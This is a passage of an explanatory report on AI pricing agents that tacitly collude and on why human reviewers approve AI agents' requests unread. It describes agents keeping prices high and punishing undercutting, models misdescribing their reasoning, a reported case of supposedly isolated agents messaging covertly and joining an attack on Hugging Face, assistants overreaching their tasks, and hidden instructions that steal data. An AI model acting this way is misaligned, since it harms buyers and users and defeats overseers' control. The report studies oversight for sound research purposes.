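It's also unclear how far these results apply outside simulations. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one seller a better product, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities. Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing, including Delta Airlines for some domestic tickets, but according to Keppo and colleagues, the practice is too recent to have produced much public data.

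### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

The most common test compares a price with the competitive and monopoly levels:

index = (price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means a competitive price and 1 a monopoly price. For GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the index is (1.79 − 1.47) ÷ (1.92 − 1.47), or about 0.71. Researchers know both benchmarks in a simulation, but a buyer has to estimate them. If the pump company pays $95 for a motor and believes that the competitive price is $90 and the monopoly price $110, the index is 0.25. But if higher copper prices have raised the competitive price to $95, the index is 0.

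The test can also miss collusion when each supplier's prices look normal. Suppose two suppliers each offer a motor for $90 in half of all weeks and for $110 in the other half. If they choose independently, both charge $110 in only a quarter of weeks, and a buyer who takes the cheaper offer pays $95 on average. If they always choose the same price, the buyer pays $100 on average, even though each supplier's own record looks the same as before.

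*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) proves that no test of one agent's prices alone can detect this kind of collusion, and reports the pattern in language-model agents. To find it, an investigator needs both suppliers' offers week by week. Even then, prices that move together do not prove collusion, because agents built on the same model may share the same errors.

### Forcing a price cut

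Tran and Yu test directly whether sellers punish undercutting. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and the random numbers it will use. In one copy, they force an agent to cut its price by 10% for one round, then compare its rival's behavior in the two copies. If both sellers were charging 1.81, the cut lowers one seller's price to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of that copy and still charge 1.81 in the other.

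To count as punishment, the rival's response has to exceed what ordinary competition would produce. Even a seller that cares only about current profit lowers its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit of the competitor's cut, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. GPT-5.2 lowered its price by 1.01 per unit, well above the 0.37 expected of such a seller. Tran and Yu also check whether the forced cut loses money overall, since a punishment that leaves undercutting profitable won't hold a cartel together.

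The test's value is clearest with two agents that Tran and Yu trained from the same small model. One trained against a rival that copied its previous price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. The researchers then paired each agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not tell them apart by price or profit.

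When the researchers forced one seller in the first pair to cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the cut earned an extra 39% of one round's competitive profit. In the second pair, the other seller matched the cut in full, and the seller forced to cut lost 18%. The first agent had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish others, so a newcomer could have undercut it without retaliation. The second could enforce a high price, although cuts of 5% or less were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced an agent that enforced a high price.

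Forcing a single price cut can miss agents that punish only large or repeated cuts. The test also requires a copy of the market, and a buyer or regulator usually can't copy a company's agent. Tran and Yu suggest testing the agent in a replica of its market or comparing price cuts across similar real markets, which would give less precise results. The pump company could at least watch how other suppliers respond when one lowers its price for an unrelated reason, such as clearing old stock.

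### Removing communication and reading the agents' reasoning

If agents can message each other, researchers can run the same market with and without messaging. If prices are lower without messaging, that suggests the messages helped the agents collude. But if prices stay high, collusion is still possible, because the agents studied by Fish and colleagues set high prices without exchanging any messages.

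Messages about cooperation are also weak evidence of collusion. When Tran and Yu let trading agents based on Qwen3-8B send one message per round, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the agents did not respond when one of them stopped cooperating.

The comparison also fails if agents find another channel to communicate through. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A finding of no such contact may also be wrong. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of coordination among OpenAI agents, traced every unexplained zero in its results to a bug in its own software.

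Investigators can also look for collusion in the reasoning that agents write before they set a price, but that reasoning may be only partly accurate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative aims accurately but misdescribed how it reached its prices. Even the model that described its reasoning most faithfully charged more than the competitive price.

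Written threats are equally unreliable. In Tran and Yu's study, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some open-weight models wrote about them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. A regulator who relied on the text would have accused several agents that posed no threat to a competitor.

### Why competition law fits tacit collusion poorly

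Competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors. If the two motor suppliers' managers agree by email to charge $100, the emails are evidence of a cartel. If each manager instead buys a pricing agent and tells it to maximise profit, the agents may also charge $100, but the managers have not agreed to anything and may not know what strategy their agents follow. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although agents based on GPT-4 had charged high prices in their experiment.

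The law can't easily ban the behaviour itself, because sellers also look at and respond to competitors' prices in competitive markets, and a company may have good reasons for a high price. A rule against matching price cuts would also stop companies from offering customers a better deal. The word "collusion" suggests unlawful intent, so Bichler and colleagues avoid it, while Reid and colleagues use it only for a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

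Authorities have a stronger case when companies share something, such as a pricing service or confidential data. The US Department of Justice took this approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the case targeted information sharing as a way to coordinate. They think their own experiment supports this theory, because prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data about its rival's past prices. But limiting that data is different from preventing competitors from pooling confidential records.

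Officials have also warned companies that they remain responsible for their software. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Such warnings put pressure on companies to understand their pricing agents, but they don't settle whether tacit collusion between agents is illegal.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents to be certified before they make market decisions. An authority could then test an agent without having to prove an agreement. But Bichler and colleagues' findings imply that certifying the model alone would mean little, because the same kind of agent can charge high or low prices depending on what information it receives. Tran and Yu found that adding one reference price to the prompt changed the prices of 12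 of 19 trained agents. A company might therefore need a new certificate whenever it changes the prompt or the data.

A buyer can make collusion harder without proving it exists. The pump company could invite more suppliers, collect sealed offers so their agents don't see one another's prices, and combine small weekly orders into larger ones. But more suppliers take more work to check, larger orders tie up money in stock, and a supplier that can't see the current price may not realise it could win the order by undercutting that price.

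## Why do people start approving requests without reading them?

The purchasing manager is the pump company's last protection against a mistaken order or an inflated price. Suppose the manager has approved several hundred payments without a problem. The next request would send a regular supplier's money to a new bank account, and the manager clicks "approve" without noticing the change.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell AI agents, consider approval fatigue a core weakness of asking users to confirm what agents do. Despite the word "fatigue", the manager could miss the new account even when well rested.

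### Five ways to miss the same request

At least five mechanisms can make a reviewer approve a request without properly reading it. Each predicts something different about when mistakes will happen.

| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Responds less and less to a prompt that always looks the same | The reviewer looks more closely when the prompt changes its appearance |
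| Declining attention | Drifts off during a long session | Misses increase over the session and decrease after a break |
| Rarity | Expects no danger, so stops looking sooner or needs more evidence to see it | Misses increase when dangerous requests become rarer, even in a short session |
| Automation bias | Accepts the machine's judgement instead of forming one | Misses decrease when the reviewer decides before seeing the machine's advice |
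| Workload | Has too little time for each request | Misses decrease when the same requests arrive more slowly |

Several of these causes often occur together, so watching the manager won't show which one is responsible. The company would have to change one condition at a time. For example, it could plant a false bank account among the requests at 9 a.m. on some days and at 4 p.m. on others. If the manager catches it only in the morning, and the queue is equally long at both times, declining attention is the likely cause. If the manager misses it at both times, a break probably won't help.

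Reid and colleagues list automation bias, repeated decisions and the loss of skills among the causes of approval fatigue. The loss of skills takes much longer to develop than the others.

### Why most rejections turn out to be wrong

Reviewers may also stop reading because they learn from experience that it rarely matters. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests is dangerous, and that a reviewer who reads them all catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, the reviewer correctly rejects 0.8 on average and wrongly rejects about 50 (5% of 999), so fewer than 2% of the rejections are right (0.8 ÷ 50.75).

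The manager's suspicion is still evidence, because a dangerous request is 16 times as likely as a harmless one to arouse it (80% ÷ 5%). But harmless requests are 999 times as common, so the odds are about 62 to 1 that a suspicious request is harmless.

Judged only by the number of correct decisions, the manager would do better to approve every request without reading it. That would give the right decision on 999 of 1,000 requests, while careful reading does so on only 950.

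If 40 requests arrive each working day, the manager wrongly rejects about two a day and stops a dangerous one roughly every six weeks. A wrong rejection has immediate consequences, such as a late delivery or an annoyed colleague, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed for months, if anyone ever notices it. The manager is therefore often reminded of the drawbacks of caution but rarely sees its benefits.

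In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had checked closely at first, then stopped once the system seemed to do good work. Others noticed only after a visible failure that they had stopped checking. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews show how people explain their own behaviour, but 12 people's memories can't establish how common it is.

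### When quick approval is reasonable

Reading every request carefully can cost more than it saves. Suppose a careful reading takes two minutes longer than a glance, the manager's time costs $60 an hour, and each wrong rejection costs $20. For 1,000 requests, the extra time costs $2,000 and the wrong rejections cost another $1,000. In return, the manager prevents 0.8 dangerous actions on average. If a glance would have caught none of them, careful reading is worthwhile only when a dangerous action would cost more than $3,750 (3,000 ÷ 0.8).

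The manager can therefore sensibly approve a price lookup at a glance, because little can go wrong. For payments that could each lose the company $50,000, the same reading would save $40,000 on average. The manager may still be tempted to skip it, because reading takes up their own time and any loss falls on the company.

People can also decide quickly because they already know the relevant facts, rather than through neglect. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that hospital staff may dismiss an alert because it is a duplicate or because they already know of an exception. Similarly, a manager who arranged a supplier's change of bank in the morning does not need to investigate it again that afternoon.

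But the calculation depends on dangerous requests staying rare, and an attacker can make them more common. The Singapore Consensus describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Even after seeing hundreds of honest requests, the manager knows little about how often an attacker's requests will arrive.

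### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People also miss more dangers when dangers are rare, even if they are still looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

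People might miss more targets because they become less able to distinguish a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. If they demand more evidence, they should also raise fewer false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices.

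The true shift may be smaller, because shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, a common sign that researchers publish striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The experiments' most useful finding for approval gates is that the shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. An agent that reports "payment completed" after each approval might have a similar effect on the manager, although the experiments did not involve approving payments.

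Without feedback, people sometimes err in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories, such as harmful and harmless. As one category became rarer, people began to put items in it they would previously have left out. A manager who never learns how past decisions turned out might similarly start to see ordinary invoices as suspicious.

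Most of the searches that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of the pictures. Dangerous requests may be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise because players had rarely seen them.

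Some misses happen because people answer before they have finished thinking. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who could correct their previous answer caught many of these mistakes. This would help the manager only if the payment had not already gone out. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because making people wait before they answer does not eliminate the effect, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

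Becker and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people find more targets when they expect them to be more common. In the first, 102 students searched for the letter T in displays where it appeared 10% of the time. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 searches, each followed by feedback on whether the student had missed a target. Later experiments indicated that the added searches worked by making the target seem more common. They helped much less with a target that looked different, so a manager who has learned to expect false bank accounts may still overlook an inflated quantity.

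### Drifting attention

Psychologists have long studied how attention declines when people watch for occasional signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in those experiments appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. An approval request also stays in view, so the manager can't miss it by looking away for a second, but can still answer it while thinking about something else.

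In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using data from 60 people, who each completed 1,420 searches for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task.

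People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In searches that contained a target, minds wandered more often in the group with rare targets. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how common targets were barely improved the researchers' predictions once they knew whether someone's mind had wandered.

Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect as well, because the competing models fitted almost equally well and two decades of earlier research suggest it does. They also randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but couldn't randomly assign mind wandering, so something else, such as low motivation, might have caused both the wandering and the misses.

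People decided faster that a display contained no target when targets were rare, but slightly more slowly when their minds had wandered, so response times could help separate the two mechanisms. A company that looks only for suspiciously fast approvals could therefore overlook a manager who leaves each request open for a minute while thinking about something else.

### Alerts that doctors override

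Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of them. The preprint had not yet passed peer review.

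Many of the alerts behind the 80% override rate may not have deserved a response. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined what happened to patients, so the override rate is weak evidence of how much harm the ignored alerts could have prevented.

A high override rate also doesn't show that clinicians are fatigued. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to measure alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in clinicians' appropriate responses from their own starting level.

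By this standard, a manager who approves 98% of requests in both the first and the tenth week shows no sign of fatigue. A manager who caught 40 of 50 planted errors in the first month and 20 of 50 in the tenth shows a decline, even if the approval rate has hardly changed.

Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians override every type at a similarly high rate, they have probably stopped distinguishing between them, which points to fatigue. In one earlier study, however, override rates varied widely by type. Alerts about drug interactions had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides in total. The clinicians may have underestimated that danger, in which case explaining its severity more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

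Other figures can roughly separate the effect of workload from that of habituation. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a patient's visit. If each drop is 30% of the previous level, a clinician who accepts half of all single alerts would accept about 17% when there are four (0.5 × 0.7³). Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of repeated alerts rose by 5%.

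Workload could explain the first result and habituation the second, but both results have other possible explanations. Doctors may already know and accept the risks for patients who trigger many alerts. A doctor who dismisses a repeated alert may have considered it carefully the first time.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians overlook the ones that could prevent harm. Similarly, after approving hundreds of harmless price lookups, the pump company's manager could approve a payment out of habit, especially if both requests appear in the same window with the same button.

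### Warnings that people no longer see

Experiments on computer security warnings show habituation more directly. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed people the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual areas of the brain dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warnings changed their appearance.

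A long day's work can't explain a response that drops at the second viewing, so habituation may set in well before fatigue. But brain activity shows how strongly people respond to an image, not whether they make the right decision about it. A warning that changes colour may catch the manager's eye without making a false account number easier to recognise.

### When the machine is usually right

Reliable machines can make people less watchful. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this in 2010, much of it from aviation. They found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it.

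Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they may act on a wrong warning or recommendation. If the payment agent labels a false invoice "matches order", a manager with automation bias will be more likely to approve it than if the agent had shown only the invoice. The rarity of false invoices alone wouldn't explain that difference, because they are equally rare in both cases.

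Reviewers also use shortcuts that are sensible most of the time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used agents at work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. This saves a lot of reading but fails when the tests don't cover the part that is wrong. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews may reflect the habits of one large company.

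### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something goes wrong. But people keep their skills by doing routine work, so the more the machine does, the less practice they have for stepping in.

At the pump company, the manager used to compare invoices by hand and knew roughly what each motor should cost. After two years of approving the agents' work, the manager may no longer notice that a price is 20% too high. A new manager who never did the work by hand may never have learned the usual prices.

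Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents act faster than people can follow, so reviewers rely on shortcuts such as a fluent explanation or a plausible plan.
2. Because the agents do most of the work, reviewers get less practice at the task and at thinking critically about it.
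3. With weaker skills, reviewers catch fewer mistakes and approve more of what they see.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents learn to produce output that is easy to approve, which weakens review further.

This position paper reports no new data. It draws on research about earlier automation, studies of people who use AI, and accounts from developers. The evidence is strongest for the first step, in which reviewers come to rely on shortcuts, because several studies describe it. For the second, loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that result initial evidence, and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

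The third and fourth steps are mostly inference. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that followed reviewers of agents for months and measured whether they caught fewer dangerous actions. They call the training loop in the fourth step "potential". The loop is plausible because research they cite found that users prefer models that agree with them, but it would occur only if developers trained on approvals without checking whether the approved actions were correct.

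Their slogan also combines letting AI do a task with checking its work, and the two may have different effects. Most of the evidence concerns people who let AI do the task. One programmer whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt rusty at coding and said this was because AI now generated all the code. Careful review might even preserve some skills, since the manager who checks every price still sees the prices. Mitchell and colleagues focus on people who do both, because whoever delegates a task to an agent usually also approves its actions.

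Reviewing an agent's requests is likely to be harder than judging search results, because the agent asks people to authorise a series of actions as it carries them out. But people adapted to search engines, and this difference doesn't show that they can't learn to review agents' requests better too.

A company could test for skill loss by choosing some reviewers at random to do the underlying work themselves one day a week. After six months, it could give all the reviewers the same set of faulty requests, with plenty of time and no advice from the agents. If those who had kept practising caught more faults, the others would be missing faults because they had lost skill, which a holiday or a shorter queue would not restore.

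## How often do people catch a dangerous agent action?

To measure how many dangerous requests reviewers miss, researchers usually plant some, so that they know which requests are dangerous. In these experiments, people caught between one in seven and about two in three of the planted requests. Much of that difference probably comes from how common the dangerous requests were and what else the reviewers had to do.

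### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default, and published a comparison of the check with human reviewers.

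Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only the tester or only the check stopped a command, and the remaining numbers can be calculated from the totals.

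| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Having them review just those commands would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6% (943 commands). If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6% of 116). The commands that got past the check were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

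Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a long run of earlier prompts can't explain most of the misses.

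Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the results support the change it was announcing. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval couldn't destroy anything they cared about, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in this experiment. That matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

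Willison (2026) agrees in his blog entry *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still misses 11%. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download files before running tests, using a command that looks ordinary but steals data. Anthropic reports that, in a separate test, its check performed well against hidden instructions, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. The testers' 13.6% doesn't cover such cases because their commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer disguised ones.

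### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a high rate is compatible with both excellent review and almost none. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

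Users are much more critical of plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. So they don't approve everything the agent shows them, but they may be rejecting plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A programmer might turn down a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas there is little to disagree with in a command to list the files in a folder.

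Data from real projects partly make up for the experiment's artificial setting. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

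But Anthropic did not assign users to modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged trivial problems more often in automated sessions, the share with serious harm would be smaller there even if such harm was equally common in both modes.

### An assistant that goes beyond its task

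People caught far more in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the United States without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted their email, arranged a trip to the airport and finalized their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach: they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

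Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the first, people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, people wrote rules in advance.

| Design | People | Average number of requests | Overreach approved when requested | Overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
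| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| A model chooses what to ask about | 44 | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| People write rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

When people had to approve every action, they blocked 60% of overreaching requests and allowed 40% (96 of 238). They also allowed 94% of necessary actions, so they were not simply refusing most requests.

Not every approval of overreach was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which few users would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Only seven people let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the 12 who approved travel insurance for $12 may have wanted it. Yan counts these actions as overreach because the task didn't call for them, and treats what people would like the assistant to do as a separate question.

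### Why the two results differ so much

Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of the dangerous commands, while Yan's participants blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, which were milder. One likely reason for the gap is that bad actions were more common in Yan's study, where they made up 39% of the actions (7 of 18). Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

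A rough calculation suggests that the higher threshold people use for rare targets, described in the previous section, could be enough to explain the gap. Suppose a reviewer rejects a request when their suspicion of it exceeds a threshold, and suspicion follows a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of bad requests will then catch only about 14% after raising the threshold by 1.3 standard deviations, even if they can still recognise bad requests equally well. Caruso and colleagues found a larger average rise, of about 1.8 standard deviations, though they studied picture searches.

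But Yan's results show that making overreach more common doesn't always help people catch it. When the model chose what to ask about, seven of the ten requests were overreach, and people still approved 46% of them. Raising the share of overreach from 39% to 70% may matter less than raising it from 2% to 39%, because people in both of Yan's groups saw overreach often enough to expect it.

The two groups also had different tasks. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work, and the prompts interrupted it. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, and their instructions compared this to supervising a new assistant. They had first answered questions about whether an assistant should read their private messages uninvited or buy a pass they had not asked for. Several of the overreaching actions closely matched these questions, so participants may have been looking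 out for them.

The wording of the requests may also have mattered. Most people understand "Read your private messages" at once, but a dangerous shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be harder to interpret. Results from a browser game suggest that technical wording can't be the whole explanation. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them.

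| Study | How common bad requests were | What the reviewers were doing | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding | 14% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | Supervising an assistant | 60% |
| Wauters | About 34% | Playing a game about threats | About 67% |

The players probably did better than most programmers would at work. They had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and Wauters warns that real threats are much rarer. Some also did well partly because they blocked safe commands along with dangerous ones. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

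None of the three studies varied only how common the bad requests were, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from rarity rather than the other differences. An experiment could settle this by giving programmers the same coding work and commands, but planting one threat for some and ten for others.

The pump company's manager is more like Anthropic's testers, with other work to do and few false payments to find. At the earlier rates of 40 requests a day and one dangerous request in 1,000, the manager would receive about ten dangerous requests a year. About four of them would get through at Yan's catch rate of 60%, and eight or nine at Anthropic's 14%.

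### Rules that people write for themselves

Yan's third group wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action before the agent started: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. Such rules might seem safer than repeated requests because people can decide calmly in advance.

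This group had the weakest protection. The assistant carried out 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60%), compared with 40% when people had to approve each action. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates the gap at 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The group also did worse than the group where a model chose what to ask about, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

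The rules did little direct harm because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask first", which sent the decision back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the rules had automatically allowed only 15.

It is less clear why this group approved so many requests. This may be partly because people who strongly objected to a kind of action chose "never", so only more permissive people saw those requests. But that can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total, since the rules also blocked 31 actions automatically. Writing the rules may have made people feel already protected. Yan's data can't confirm this, and participants reported feeling about equally in control in all three designs.

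Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which could also have affected the comparison. The result was similar without the added people, with a gap of 25 percentage points, but that left only 16 people in the group.

Many participants did not act on their own earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, they had judged examples that closely matched the later actions. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve something they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but they weren't asked why.

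Participants missed their clearest chance to block overreach when they set the rule for accessing private information. Both of the assistant's actions of this kind were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask first". Their choice was understandable, because they could not know in advance which actions the assistant would attempt. But "ask first" protects people only as well as they review each request, and the same is true for the pump company's manager with a rule such as "ask me before paying a new bank account".

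The rules did reduce the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they saved little time because writing them also took time. The total was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for approving every action, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The saving could grow over weeks of use, because people would write the rules only once.

### Faults that pass the tests

Reviewers can miss faults even when they have plenty of time. After the interviews described in the previous section, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct for two tasks, failed the supplied tests for two, and had a silent defect for the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

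Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they still rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

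Participants relied on the supplied tests alone in only six of the 71 cases. When they missed a fault, it was usually because they had checked the wrong thing. In 34 of the 43 misses, no check exposed the fault. In five more, a check exposed it but the participant didn't realise what the result meant, and in the other four, the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it. A record showing that a reviewer ran tests and asked questions therefore doesn't establish that they examined the part that could go wrong.

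Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time went into making the repair.

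A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions performed. More of their checks exposed the fault in the second round, though they didn't check more often. Practice may have helped as well as the feedback.

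### Do reviewers become more lenient with experience?

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but many people review agents' work for months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest.

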